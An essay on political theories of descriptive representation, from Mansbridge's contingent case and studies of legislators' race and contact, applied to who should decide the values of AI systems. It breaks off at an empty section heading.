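# Distrust and unformed interests as reasons for descriptive representatives in decisions on AI values

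## What is a descriptive representative, and why might the need for one depend on context?

A descriptive representative has a life and background similar to those of the people they represent, such as a farmer who speaks for farmers, a woman who speaks for women, or a councillor who grew up in the town that elected her. Political theorists have disagreed since the eighteenth century about how much this similarity matters, mostly when discussing parliaments. The same disagreement applies to decisions about how artificial intelligence (AI) systems should behave, such as what a chatbot refuses to do, whose side it takes in a dispute and how it treats the person using it. AI companies now settle most of these AI value questions themselves. Anyone who wants to include outsiders has to decide which ones, and whether their backgrounds should count.

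In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge (1999) defines descriptive representatives as people who share visible traits, such as skin colour or sex, or experiences with those they represent. She places shared experience at the core of the idea, though few commentators have taken "descriptive" to mean more than looks. Townspeople reason this way when they prefer a candidate born locally. The rule in the US Constitution that only a natural-born citizen may become president rests on a similar belief, that "one of us" will be loyal to our interests.

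### Standing for people and acting for them

Much of the vocabulary comes from Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* still frames the debate. Pitkin distinguished four views of representation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Political Representation*, gives the standard for each. Formalistic representation concerns how representatives obtained their position and whether constituents can remove them, and it has no standard for how well they behave in office. Symbolic representation is judged by whether the represented accept the representative, and descriptive representation by how accurately the representative resembles them. Substantive representation means acting for the interests of the represented, whoever does it, and is judged by what the representative achieves for them.

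Symbols and likenesses, such as portraits, stand for people without doing anything on their behalf. A substantive representative acts for people and may not resemble them at all, as is often the case with a lawyer and her client.

Given this distinction, many theorists concluded that resemblance was the wrong goal. Pitkin thought a descriptive conception left no room for leadership or initiative. Roland Pennock wrote in 1979, "No one would argue that morons should be represented by morons." Mansbridge collected these criticisms and noted that even advocates of group representation shared them. Will Kymlicka called the general idea of mirror representation untenable, and Iris Marion Young observed that we cannot infer what representatives do from their likeness to constituents.

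Research on legislatures seemed to confirm the theorists' doubts. Irene Diamond studied New Hampshire, which in the 1970s had a higher percentage of women legislators than any other US state, and found that most of these women did not see themselves as acting for women. Carol Swain studied Black members of Congress and concluded in 1993 that having more Black officeholders would not necessarily bring more representation of Black Americans' tangible interests.

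Neither finding settles the matter. New Hampshire paid its legislators $200 a year in 1972 and few people competed for the seats, so the job attracted many older homemakers who had little interest in a political career. A different route into office might have brought in women who behaved differently. Swain's "not necessarily" leaves open the possibility that Black representatives serve Black constituents better on some questions or at some times.

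### A contingent answer

Mansbridge was once a sceptic of descriptive representation. She cites a 1979 article she wrote with Kay Schlozman among the works holding that a legislator's sex had no predictable relation to support for women's interests. Twenty years later she still accepted the sceptics' test, which is how well representatives serve the substantive interests of the people they represent. Where someone from outside the group can do that better, she counts it as a major argument against descriptive representation. But she no longer thought the test gave the same result everywhere. Virginia Sapiro had argued in 1981 that having women in office was necessary for representing women, though not sufficient. Mansbridge adopted most of Sapiro's reasons but dropped the claim of necessity. She argued that the benefits of descriptive representation vary with circumstances, and that a group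 should accept its disadvantages where the benefits are large.

She named four contexts in which disadvantaged groups gain most:

- Communication between groups is poor, often because of distrust. A history of domination tends to leave the dominant group inattentive and the subordinate group wary. Communicative distrust, in this sense, stops members of one group from speaking candidly to members of another, or from being understood by them.
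- Interests are uncrystallized. The issues are so new that people, candidates and parties have not yet worked out positions on them.
- Society has in the past treated the group as unfit to rule, for instance by denying its members the vote.
- The government has little legitimacy in the eyes of the group, typically after discrimination against it.

When distrust impairs communication or a group's interests are not yet fully formed, descriptive representatives improve deliberation, and so improve the group's substantive representation. In the remaining contexts, they bring other benefits. When members of a group once barred from voting hold office in numbers, the public meaning of belonging to that group changes, and Mansbridge cared more about the effect on the minds of the "haves" than on those of the "have-nots". When people from a group with little faith in the government see others like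 themselves making law, they may feel present in the decision and accept it more readily. A legislator could have some of these effects without changing a colleague's mind. So anyone who defends a reserved seat by claiming that it leads to better decisions has to show that it improves deliberation, and cannot rely on the seat's value as a sign of equal standing.

In *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited*, Mansbridge (2023) described contingency as her contribution to a debate that Anne Phillips and Melissa Williams had opened. She traced the idea to her earlier fieldwork in two participatory democracies, where she had found that equal power mattered less when members' interests did not conflict and they respected one another equally. She judged the four contexts still relevant in most cases, but conceded that her original analysis had said too little about situations in which only power can counteract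 power. It had also understated how little descriptive representatives can do, alone or together, against embedded racism and sexism. She considered the four contexts close to irrelevant where a treaty gives an Indigenous people the right to its own representatives against a background of deep historical injustice, since that right holds whether or not communication is good.

### A small copy of the population, or more seats for some

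A body can be made to mirror the public in two ways. Microcosmic selection makes the whole body a small copy of the population, usually by lottery. John Adams and the American Anti-Federalists admired this form, and according to Mansbridge, almost all of Pitkin's arguments against descriptive representation were directed at it. Selective descriptive representation keeps the ordinary selection process but raises the share of particular groups that the process underrepresents. A legislature or party can do this with descriptive seats, which only members of a named group may fill, or a state can redraw its electoral districts. Mansbridge regards the selective form as compensation for obstacles that certain groups face, since without those obstacles one would expect their share of the legislature to roughly match their share of the population.

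A parliament chosen by lot would probably be less skilled than an elected one, which is the reasonable point in Pennock's remark, but nobody would have to decide which groups deserve a place. Mansbridge thinks selective representation loses little skill. However, somebody has to choose the groups, and choosing them can encourage essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share one nature that no outsider has.

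Lotteries are best suited to advisory bodies. In a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Organisers call the larger versions panels or assemblies. Mansbridge wrote in 1999 that such juries already had a notable track record, and she advised keeping microcosmic bodies advisory and experimental for a good while.

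However, a fair draw for a small body can leave out the people whom a decision affects most. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the population, a jury of 24 people drawn purely by lot will include none of its members about 62 per cent of the time (0.98^24 ≈ 0.62). Organisers who want to be sure the group is present have to reserve a place for it, which adds a selective element to the lottery.

### Why discussion calls for shared experience more than voting does

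James Morone and Theodore Marmor made a well-known version of the objection that nobody can say which groups to include. In 1981 they criticised a US health-planning law that required the citizens on local advisory boards to be broadly representative of the area's social, economic, linguistic and racial make-up. They wrote that common sense rebels against representing left-handers or redheads, and then asked about Lithuanians, Italians, Jews and the uneducated. Other writers treated the question of which groups to include as unanswerable.

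Mansbridge finds the answer fairly easily by asking what a representative body is for. In its deliberative work, members try to understand what is good for everyone, what is good for particular constituents, and where interests really conflict. In its aggregative work, they settle the remaining conflicts by counting votes. Left-handers should have a voice in deliberation when their perspective is relevant, as in a discussion of how to design surgical instruments. They should have proportionate weight in the vote when their interests conflict with other people's. On the great majority of questions neither condition holds, and the number of left-handed members doesn't matter. She applies the same rule to redheads, Lithuanians and everyone else on the list.

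Suppose now that every member of the legislature is right-handed. This need not affect the vote. A right-handed legislator will vote as left-handers wish if they can punish her at the next election for doing otherwise, and aggregation requires nothing more. Mansbridge grants, however, that a left-handed legislator would be more likely to work hard at drafting a bill and gathering support for it.

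Deliberation is harder to do on someone else's behalf. A right-hander can learn a good deal about left-handers by reading and living with them, which is enough for many purposes. But discussion is open-ended, and someone may propose a change to an instrument's handle halfway through a meeting. A person who has struggled with such handles for years may spot the problem at once, even if a well-briefed colleague has nothing in her notes about it. Mansbridge finds this advantage in both vertical communication (between representatives and the people they represent) and horizontal communication (among representatives).

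Mansbridge accepts that in theory one left-hander would be enough, since an insight needs stating only once, but gives several reasons why disadvantaged groups usually want their full proportional share in practice. People develop unfamiliar ideas better together. A lone member may hesitate to voice a minority view, and colleagues may attribute it to personal eccentricity. Committees work out much of the detail of policy, and one person cannot sit on all of them.

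Her most important reason is that members of a group disagree with one another. Her example is two Black members of the US House of Representatives. William Gray, as chairman of the Budget Committee, did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget. George Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing Yasser Arafat a visa. She argues that Congress represented African Americans far more richly in deliberation with both men than it would have with only one. A panel with only one descriptive representative for each group loses most of this benefit.

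### Presence and ideas

These disputes rest on two conceptions of fair representation, which the British political theorist Anne Phillips (2000), in *Democracy and the Representation of Difference and The Politics of Presence*, calls a politics of ideas and a politics of presence. In a politics of ideas, an assembly is fair when it contains the range of citizens' opinions in the right proportions. John Stuart Mill held this view, arguing in 1861 that minorities of opinion should have seats according to their numbers. He favoured a scheme that would let electors vote for a candidate from any locality, and he was not interested in whether members came from different occupations or social strata. The doctrine of the party mandate is similar, because if representatives must carry out the programme they stood on, it hardly matters whether they are men or women, black or white. A politics of ideas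 has the advantage of letting people define themselves by what they think and giving voters a promise against which to check their representative's conduct.

Phillips argues for presence as a supplement, and her argument depends on how much freedom representatives have. Most voters expect their representatives to deliberate and sometimes to criticise their own party. Good judgment requires knowledge, which people acquire through experience, so an assembly drawn almost entirely from one social caste will produce skewed policy even if every member is conscientious. This matters most in what Mansbridge calls introspective representation, where representatives act on their own judgment and voters rely on having chosen someone who thinks as they do. Phillips thinks some kinds of experience are harder to convey than others. She finds it plausible that an agricultural expert could represent the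 interests of farmers, but much less plausible that a male expert on gender could represent the perspectives of women.

Phillips also acknowledges the limits of presence. The share of women in the British House of Commons doubled at the 1997 election, from just over 9 per cent to just over 18 per cent, mostly through affirmative action by the Labour Party. The new Labour government then decided to end special benefits for single parents. Constituency parties had selected many of the new members partly because they were women, but voters had elected them as Labour candidates, and Phillips asks what right they would have had to set their own views against the party's. She returned to the problem in a 2023 interview with Asenbaum, *The politics of presence revisited*, saying that presence and competing ideas are "not exclusive alternatives", and that representatives remain responsible for at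 least some of the party ideas on which they won election. How much a representative's background matters therefore depends a good deal on how much the party has already decided in its programme.

### Who decides how AI systems behave

No electorate has given anyone a programme to follow on AI value questions. A company first trains a model on a very large body of text, from which it learns statistical patterns, and then trains it further to shape its behaviour. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes the main techniques for this second stage. In one, people judge the model's answers, and the company trains the model to give the kinds of answer they prefer. In another, the company writes a set of principles, often called a constitution, and uses it to steer the training. Anthropic drew on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights for the constitution of its Claude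 models. Other developers call a similar document a model specification. Companies sometimes ask members of the public what the rules should be, but they decide when to ask and what to do with the replies.

Collecting ratings looks much like aggregation. The company pools many separate judgments from people who never need to talk to one another, and an experience that only a few raters share will have little weight in the total. Drafting the principles is closer to deliberation, so if Mansbridge is right, shared experience contributes more among the drafters than among the raters.

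Neither drafters nor raters face an election, which weakens one of Mansbridge's arguments for doing without descriptive representatives. Left-handers could trust the right-handed legislator to represent them because they could vote her out, but users of an AI model cannot vote out the people who write its principles. At best they have what Mansbridge calls surrogate representation, in which someone they did not elect speaks for them. Her usual example is a legislator from another district, who still answers to that district's voters.

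Arguments for descriptive representation in parliaments may not all apply to an AI panel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wendy Salkin found in 2024 that many of them suit legislatures but apply less well to people who speak for a group without holding formal political office. Salkin also pointed out a problem with the strongest claims about understanding. If only members of a group can access its perspective, a descriptive representative cannot convey it to outsiders, and her presence on a mixed panel would achieve nothing. The case for descriptive seats on an AI panel therefore has to rest on the weaker claim that members of a group notice and explain certain things more readily than others do.

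The people who draft an AI model's principles have to choose general ones for requests that no one has yet made, and they choose them partly based on what they have seen and lived through. Caputo compares an AI model to a judge faced with a case that statutes and precedents do not settle, and he asks whether anyone can specify in advance, in ordinary language, how a decision-maker should act in a truly new situation. If a company could write down the right answer to every request beforehand, it would only need to collect the public's opinions and apply them, and the drafters' backgrounds would matter as little as the background of a representative under a strict mandate.

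## How does distrust between groups block communication, and what does shared experience repair?

A person's experience improves a group's decision only if she describes it frankly and the others take her seriously. Mansbridge describes how, when one group has long held power over another, the dominant group becomes inattentive and the subordinate group distrustful. Distrust can keep members of the subordinate group from speaking frankly, and inattention can keep the dominant group from taking them seriously.

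Suppose a tenant has complained twice to her city councillor about how the police treat her sons, and received a form letter each time. When she writes again, she asks about a broken street light, because she risks nothing by asking and might get a result. Her neighbours do the same. The councillor reads a stack of letters about street lights and concludes that the district is content with its police. He therefore doesn't raise the subject, and his silence confirms the tenant's distrust. Distrust can thus keep even a conscientious councillor from getting the information he most needs, without anyone lying to him.

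Distrust also affects how the tenant hears the councillor. If he later warns her that her proposal for a police review board has a legal flaw, she may assume that he wants to block it. She then cannot tell his good advice from his bad advice.

Mansbridge argues that shared experience helps people communicate because they can often read one another's signals and use a shorthand that both understand. They can also trust each other because they have belonged to the same subordinate group. Donald Payne, a Black member of Congress, told Carol Swain that his Black constituents felt comfortable with him and could tell that he felt comfortable with them. The tenant would have less to explain to a councillor whose own brothers had trouble with the police, and she would risk less by explaining it.

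Before she writes, though, the tenant can judge a representative only by outward signs. In her 2023 essay, Mansbridge took up a point by Magda Hinojosa and Kendall Funk that representatives can make a shared identity more or less noticeable through dress, hairstyle, phrasing and social media posts. Constituents may read these as signs that a representative is open to hearing from them. A representative who shares their background but plays it down may therefore hear less from them.

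This kind of distrust differs from a low opinion of government, since someone can think well of Congress and still hesitate to tell her own congressman her views. When Mansbridge wrote in 1999, US surveys did not show Black respondents reporting more general distrust of "the government" than white respondents, or women more than men.

The problem extends beyond race and sex. In 2023 Mansbridge described class as a growing source of communicative distrust, because educated elites had come to dominate left-wing parties in the United States, Britain and France, and many legislatures had lost members from working-class backgrounds. She suggested that this loss might partly explain the rise of authoritarian populists, who often do not share their supporters' background but say what some of them think. If so, a leader can win a distrustful group's confidence without sharing its members' experience,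 and their confidence does not prove that the leader understands their interests.

### Senator Bayh and the Equal Rights Amendment

Mansbridge's main example comes from the campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment (ERA), a proposed addition to the US Constitution that would guarantee equal rights regardless of sex. In 1970, Birch Bayh of Indiana was arguably the senator most sympathetic to it. He advised the amendment's supporters, but he was also a gatekeeper for their proposal because of his position on the Judiciary Committee. Early on, he suggested different wording based on the Fourteenth Amendment, which already protected equal rights based on race. The supporters rejected it because they thought it would weaken the amendment. They distrusted Bayh, and their distrust grew much stronger after they dealt with the young man from an Ivy League university whom he had assigned to the project.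 He reportedly described them as "hysterical".

Congress passed the amendment in 1972, but too few states ratified it before the deadline. Mansbridge, who wrote a book about the defeat, names uncertainty over the amendment's effects as one of the main causes. She believes Bayh's wording would have greatly reduced that uncertainty and is not convinced it would have weakened the amendment.

She then considers what might have happened if the Senate had included a powerful progressive woman such as Patricia Schroeder, who later served in the House. The supporters would "undoubtedly" have chosen this senator as their mentor, and the senator would "almost certainly" not have given the job to such an insensitive aide. The senator "might even" have persuaded the supporters to accept the Fourteenth Amendment wording, which would "very probably" have led to ratification. The Supreme Court would then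 have treated sex as a suspect category and applied much stricter review to laws that distinguish between men and women.

These phrases have no fixed values, but a rough calculation shows how the doubts compound. If "undoubtedly" means 95 per cent, "might" means 50 and "very probably" means 80, the chance of ratification is 38 per cent (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8), even assuming a senator who did not exist.

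Mansbridge's argument does not depend on the amendment being ratified. She allows that the woman senator and the activists might have talked the matter through and kept the original wording, knowing that the amendment could fail. They would still have deliberated better, because they would have judged the proposal by its likely effects instead of by their suspicion of the man who made it. It is harder to tell how much of that suspicion was due to Bayh's sex. A more courteous aide might have removed much of it, and a woman senator who cared little about the amendment would not have helped its supporters.

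Mansbridge concludes from the episode that, in general, the wider the communication gap between a dominant and a subordinate group, the more the subordinate group needs descriptive representatives. She thinks the gap is probably smaller between men and women than between Black and white Americans. If she is right on both counts, a representative from their own group should help communication more for Black constituents than for women.

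### Who contacts whom

The early evidence fitted this prediction. Mansbridge relied on a 1996 conference paper by the political scientist Claudine Gay, who found that Black constituents were more likely to contact their representative in Congress if that person was Black. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study for women in 1997 and found that they were no more likely to contact a woman representative than a man. But two groups are very few for testing a rule about degree.

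Haynes's result is compatible with the story of Bayh, in which women distrusted a man, because a count of contacts would not measure that kind of distrust. The ERA's supporters had no difficulty contacting Bayh, but after consulting him they did not believe his advice.

Gay (2002), in *Spirals of Trust?*, used ten national election surveys from 1980 to 1998, with 1,900 Black and 13,028 white respondents. Respondents reported whether they, or family members living with them, had ever contacted their representative in Congress or the representative's office. To separate race from party, she compared only people whose representatives were Democrats. She also controlled for the representative's voting record and years in office, and for the constituent's politics, education and income. She estimated that an average Black Democrat had a 16.7 per cent chance of having contacted a Black representative,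 compared with 8.8 per cent for a white one.

White constituents showed a larger gap. Their estimated chance of having made contact was 19.5 per cent with a white representative and 8 per cent with a Black one. Mansbridge's explanation doesn't easily account for this, because it attributes distrust to the group with a history of subordination. Gay suggested that white constituents might doubt whether Black legislators were available to them. People may also prefer to deal with members of their own group, whatever the history between the groups. Party has a similar effect. A study by David Broockman and Timothy Ryan, reported in Washington Monthly (2016), found that people were more likely to contact legislators from their own party, though members of the other party represented them too.

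History still affects which group loses more from this reluctance. In Gay's sample, only about 2 per cent of white respondents had a Black representative, while about 75 per cent of Black respondents did not have one. Even if both groups were equally hesitant, Congress would miss far more of what Black constituents could tell it than of what white constituents could.

Gay also found that Black constituents were equally likely to expect a Black or a white legislator to be "very helpful" with a problem. Yet they contacted Black legislators more often, perhaps because doing so felt easier. She mentions that Black legislators often opened downtown offices with mainly Black staff, which could have made contact feel easier even if the legislators themselves had no shared experience with constituents.

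Surveys like Gay's have another weakness. Of Gay's 785 respondents with Black representatives, all but 58 lived in majority-minority districts, which differ from other districts in many ways. Broockman (2014), in *Distorted Communication, Unequal Representation*, avoided this problem by working in Maryland, where some districts elect several legislators and have both Black and white ones. His field experiment offered 8,829 residents the chance to communicate with a named legislator, who was Black for some and white for others. Residents were less likely to communicate with a legislator of another race. According to his summary for the think tank Demos, Black residents were twice as willing to communicate with Black legislators as with white ones.

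Broockman's experiment made different offers to people in the same districts, so its comparison doesn't depend on where they lived. This makes it better evidence than Gay's surveys that a representative's race itself affects who makes contact. However, it measured only whether people were willing to communicate, not how candid they were.

Some of these gaps may have narrowed. *White Democrats' Growing Support for Black Politicians* (Mikkelborg 2025) describes a change in white Democrats' attitudes since the period Gay studied. But in 2023 Mansbridge, citing Gay and Broockman, still held that Black constituents were more likely to contact Black representatives.

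### Representing people in other districts

Bayh represented Indiana, but he acted as a surrogate representative for women across the country who could not vote for him. Surrogates don't have to share the background of the people they speak for. For example, a voter whose candidate loses can often rely on legislators elsewhere who hold the same political views.

Mansbridge thinks that descriptive representation is often most useful when people rely on a surrogate, a legislator who speaks for them but is elected by a different district. Her example is Mickey Leland, a Black Democrat who represented a Texas district in Congress. Black people throughout the region brought their concerns to him, and his district administrator told Carol Swain that Leland had to be "the [Black] Congressman for the entire Southwest". People who distrusted their own representative could reach Congress through him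 instead.

The arrangement works only if the surrogate answers, and helping people in other districts wins few votes. Broockman, in *Black Politicians Are More Intrinsically Motivated To Advance Blacks' Interests* (2013), tested whether Black legislators help them anyway. Broockman got the idea from a Black state legislator, who said that he answered every letter from Black people outside his district and that his white colleagues did not.

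Broockman emailed all 6,928 US state legislators under the name Tyrone Washington, which most Americans would take for a Black man's name, and asked how to get unemployment benefits. He randomised whether each email came from a city in the legislator's district or from one far away in the same state. He analysed 5,593 emails, leaving out addresses that did not work and legislators who might have seen the message twice. Legislators answered 55.5 per cent of the emails from inside their district and 28.9 per cent from outside.

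Legislators who were not Black were 27.5 percentage points less likely to reply when the sender lived outside their district, compared with 14.7 points for Black legislators. Broockman concluded that Black legislators depended less on political rewards and were more likely to want to help Black people for its own sake.

Black legislators were about 10 points less likely than others to answer emails from inside their district. Their response rate fell less for emails from outside, but this left them only about 3 points ahead on those emails. The difference is clearer in a subset of 717 legislators whom Broockman matched by party and by the income and Black share of the population in their districts. In this subset, Black and other legislators answered local emails at similar rates, but the response rate for outside emails fell by 18.5 points more among those who were not Black.

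Broockman had too few Black legislators to test how they responded to a white sender, so he could not directly rule out that Black legislators are simply kinder to strangers. Democrats generally support unemployment insurance more than Republicans do, but they were no more likely to answer emails from outside their districts, which counts against sympathy for the unemployed as the explanation. The experiment supports the part of Mansbridge's account that concerns inattention, but it does not show whether people would have trusted the replies.

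### What changes during a conversation

In *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (2019), Marcella Alsan, Owen Garrick and Grant Graziani invited Black men in Oakland, California, to a clinic offering preventive care and randomly assigned each man a Black or non-Black male doctor. The men chose services before meeting the doctor and again after talking with him. The two groups chose a similar number of services before the meeting. Afterwards, the men with Black doctors were much more likely to choose each service, particularly invasive ones such as blood tests.

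The timing suggests that the conversation made the difference. If the men had just wanted a Black doctor, the groups should already have differed in their first choices. The men were also more likely to talk to Black doctors about other health problems, so these doctors learned more from their patients, as well as persuading them more often. Mansbridge describes this two-way exchange, which failed between Bayh and the ERA's supporters.

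The study used a small team of doctors, however, so the personal manner of a few men could have influenced the results. The setting was also very different from politics. A patient speaks in private about his own body and can act on the advice at once, while a representative has to relay what she hears to other people and persuade them, which the experiment did not test. The experiment is evidence that shared background can help vertical communication, but it provides little evidence about horizontal communication.

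### Feeling better represented without trusting the system

The political scientist Katherine Tate doubts that such gains change much. In *Descriptive Representation under Group Conflict Scenarios* (2023), she argues that new representatives are not always accepted, that their successes can mobilise opponents, and that they face pressure to moderate their positions and speak less. A Black legislator may hear candidly from Black constituents but tone down what they said when she passes it on to her colleagues, so that communication improves between her and her constituents but remains poor inside the legislature.

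Tate's more recent work suggests that this pressure does not silence them. In a book with two co-authors, she finds that Black members of Congress are significantly more likely than other members of either party to speak about race and advocate for Black constituents' concerns, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Black representation in Congress crucial for advancing equality in policy* (2026). Even if they moderate their views, they may still say much that other members would not.

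Her objection also concerns trust. As Mansbridge summarises it, Black constituents feel better represented by Black representatives but do not come to trust the larger political system more. Women may likewise rate women representatives more highly without feeling that they have more influence over the system. In Gay's surveys, having a representative of one's own race similarly made almost no difference to approval of Congress. The one exception was a small effect among Black conservatives, who approved of Congress slightly more when their representative was white.

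An increase in a group's representation could fail to raise trust because few people notice it. Americans often misjudge who serves in government. *Public Perceptions of Minority Inclusion and Feelings of Political Efficacy* cites Stauffer's 2021 argument that people judge institutions by how many women they think hold office, whatever the true number.

Mansbridge accepted Tate's points, but they weaken Mansbridge's claim about communication less than they weaken any promise of general reconciliation. The tenant can tell a councillor she trusts about her sons while remaining sure that the city council will do nothing. The council will then be better informed, though it may still do nothing. Anyone who adds descriptive seats to make a distrustful group trust the whole institution is relying on an effect that Gay did not find.

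### When exclusion is deliberate

This argument assumes that the dominant group would act differently if it understood more. In *Exclusion by Design*, Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2023) think Mansbridge was too optimistic about that. They distinguish exclusion that persists from the past, such as the after-effects of denying women the vote, from what they call bad faith exclusion, in which people in power keep others out to preserve their own position. More time and better conversation may reduce the first kind, but people who exclude others deliberately don't want to learn from them.

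Their examples come mainly from the Republican Party under Donald Trump. They describe a photograph of Vice President Mike Pence and members of the House Freedom Caucus, none of them women or people of colour, discussing removing maternity coverage from a health law. They also compare the two parties in the House of Representatives. Between 1999 and 2020, the Democratic members went from 81 to 62 per cent male and from 74 to 57 per cent white. In 2020 the Republican members were still 94 per cent male and 95 per cent white. These figures show that time alone had not made the Republican membership diverse, but they do not by themselves prove an intent to exclude, since the pool of candidates and voters' choices also affect who wins seats.

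Clayton and colleagues point out that Mansbridge treats Bayh as acting in good faith but unable to get his message across. A woman senator could have helped because Bayh and the activists wanted the same thing. If he had wanted the amendment to fail, the activists would have been right to distrust him, and a representative who persuaded them to trust him would have harmed them.

People who deliberately exclude a group may still welcome a few of its members who agree with them. They then appear inclusive while giving up little. A company that sets up a panel on how its AI system should behave could do the same by picking members who agree with it. Clayton and colleagues therefore want quotas, which guarantee a group's presence even when those in power don't want it. They also expect larger numbers to bring a wider range of views, with some members accepting existing arrangements and others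 challenging them.

Even then, a clear message may not bring prompt action. In 2019 the Senate's three Black members, Republican Tim Scott and Democrats Kamala Harris and Cory Booker, introduced a bill against lynching. They clearly had no trouble explaining what they wanted, but the measure did not become law until 2022.

Mansbridge called the distinction between the two kinds of exclusion crucial. She replied that she had never expected members of dominant groups to learn what they should do, or to act in good faith, without outside incentives. She had also become pessimistic about training schemes and similar ways of bringing more women into politics, and she favoured some kinds of quotas outside the United States much more than she had in 1999. She cited research by Ana Catalano Weeks showing that quotas for women can come to seem natural and can give women more power in the legislature.

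Despite her reply, the original argument still holds for cases like the tenant's, where the councillor would act on what the tenant knows if she told him. A member with a voice but no vote could make a real difference there. But if the councillor already knows about her sons and prefers to leave the police alone, the tenant needs someone who can outvote him or remove him from office.

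## Why does shared background matter more when interests are not yet formed?

When interests on an issue are uncrystallized, people may have nothing definite to tell anyone, unlike the tenant, who knows what she would like to tell her councillor. Mansbridge gives three signs of such an issue: it has not been on the political agenda for long, candidates have taken no public positions on it, and parties are not organised around it. Such an issue can still matter a great deal to the people it affects.

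Sometimes interests are unformed across most of a country's politics. After communism fell in Eastern and Central Europe, hundreds of new parties had to decide what they stood for. One Polish party chose a deliberately meaningless name, Party X, and another described itself as "slightly West of center". Voters could learn almost nothing from these labels about how either party would act in parliament.

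In an established democracy, voters usually know roughly where the parties stand on economic questions, while other issues are still taking shape. In 1999, Mansbridge thought that gender issues were less settled in the United States than race issues, and that both were less settled than class issues. Questions about AI values may or may not be unsettled in this way, depending on how far parties have taken them up.

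### Choosing a person instead of a programme

Mansbridge argues that when parties offer little guidance, voters often do best to pick someone who resembles them in the ways that matter for the issues they expect to arise. They might look for someone from their own area, class or ethnic group. Mansbridge thinks Americans originally gave each locality its own representative partly for this reason.

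The strategy relies on introspective representation, which is common in the US Congress because parties there have little control over their members. Voters influence the outcome much more by choosing a representative than by threatening to remove her later. If they chose well, she will act as they would have wished, even on issues nobody had considered on election day.

In 1981, when the Illinois legislature was about to vote on the Equal Rights Amendment, Mansbridge asked several members how they knew what their constituents thought of it. One rural legislator said that people in his district felt as he did, because "they were brought up the same way that I am, or was". The amendment had not been on the agenda when he won his seat, and he had not consulted anyone since. He was practicing introspective representation, inferring his constituents' views from his own, though his confidence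 does not prove that he was right.

Voters who choose this way look at more than one trait. A Black member of Congress told the political scientist Richard Fenno that when he voted his conscience as a Black man, he necessarily represented the Black community. Mansbridge points out that his constituents could also judge him by his accent, choice of words and body language. By contrast, some African Americans did not expect General Colin Powell to act as they would, partly because of his West Indian background and partly because of his manner and politics.

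Candidates know that voters look for signs of shared background, and some fake them. While campaigning in Texas, President Gerald Ford tried and failed to eat a tamale to show Mexican American voters that he was like them. Voters who choose a representative for her judgment may hear little from her after the election, so a false impression can do lasting harm. Mansbridge therefore insists that communication during the selection be open and accurate.

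Once the representative is in office, horizontal communication, between her and her colleagues, matters most here. Constituents cannot write to her about a proposal nobody has made yet, but when it is made she can judge it by her own experience, as a left-hander can when someone suggests a new handle for a surgical instrument. Her colleagues may also take her more seriously. Barney Frank, an openly gay member of Congress, suggested to Mansbridge that belonging to an affected group gives a legislator moral force when she asks others for their votes.

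### Issues that arose after the election

In 1993, Carol Moseley-Braun of Illinois was the only Black member of the US Senate. Senator Jesse Helms tried to renew the United Daughters of the Confederacy's patent on a design featuring the Confederate flag, through an amendment to an unrelated bill. Moseley-Braun argued vehemently that the Senate should not endorse the flag, and enough senators then changed their minds to defeat the amendment.

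Electoral pressure explains little of what Moseley-Braun did. The flag was not an issue in Illinois, and Mansbridge is sure that Moseley-Braun had never mentioned it in her campaign. Voters were unlikely to punish her for staying silent, because without her the amendment would have passed unnoticed. She later used the episode to strengthen her support among Democrats, so ambition may have played some part. Mansbridge thinks Moseley-Braun acted mainly because her experience led her to notice the flag and be offended by it. That experience also helped her find words that persuaded other senators.

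Many white senators objected to the flag once she had spoken, but someone first had to notice a problem in a routine patent renewal. The case cannot show how often such problems go unnoticed, because nobody keeps a list of the measures that pass for that reason.

Women legislators have brought up sexual violence and harassment in a similar way. In Illinois, the Commission on the Status of Women proposed a bill that, among other things, made marital rape a crime. The commission was bipartisan and included the antifeminist campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, so its members did not share a political outlook. Mansbridge found that women raised such issues in one state legislature after another, before the main parties had taken opposing positions on them.

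The same Illinois bill shows how a descriptive representative can miss differences within a group. It required a man accused of rape to show that the woman had consented, whereas previously she had to show that she had not. This change was difficult for Black women to support, given the history of lynching, racism in the police and the different rates at which courts convicted Black and white men. Only one of the commission's 16 members was a Black woman, and Mansbridge could not tell whether the commission had discussed these concerns. She argues that a group's internal differences most need representing when an issue is first taking shape, because that shape may last.

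In 1991 the Senate was considering Clarence Thomas for the Supreme Court when Anita Hill accused him of sexual harassment. No member of Congress could have campaigned on the accusation. Women from the House of Representatives went to the Senate to demand that it delay the vote. The Senate heard Hill's testimony and then confirmed Thomas. The congresswomen had made other legislators pay attention to an issue they might have passed over, but they had no vote on the nomination.

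### Ten issues and one cue

An example with invented numbers can help show when a voter should prefer background to party. Suppose she expects her representative to face ten issues, some settled and some unformed. If she chooses by party label, her representative will agree with her considered view on 90 per cent of the settled issues but only 52 per cent of the unformed ones, which is little better than chance. If she chooses by shared background, her representative will agree with her on 65 per cent of both kinds.

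Suppose she can use only one of these cues. If *u* of the ten issues are unformed, she can expect agreement on 9 − 0.38*u* issues if she chooses by party and on 6.5 if she chooses by background. Choosing by party gives 6.72 with six unformed issues and 6.34 with seven, so she should choose by background only if at least seven are unformed.

The result depends heavily on how well background predicts her views. If it predicts only 55 per cent of them, party is still the better cue with nine unformed issues (5.58 against 5.5), and she should choose by background only if all ten are unformed. The result also depends on how much she cares about each issue. If background predicts 65 per cent of her views and each unformed issue matters three times as much to her as a settled one, background becomes the better cue once four issues are unformed.

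In ordinary elections, then, party will usually be the better guide. Research by Sue Thomas and Susan Mezey, cited by Mansbridge, found that party predicted US legislators' positions on several feminist issues better than sex did, although sex had an effect of its own. But a voter can often use both cues by choosing among candidates of her own party. When three issues are unformed, party alone gives her agreement on 7.86 issues. Choosing a candidate who also shares her background raises this to 8.25, if background is as informative within a party as it is in general. Party labels are of little use in filling a seat on a body that deals only with new issues, so even a weak cue from background may help there.

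### What party programmes leave out

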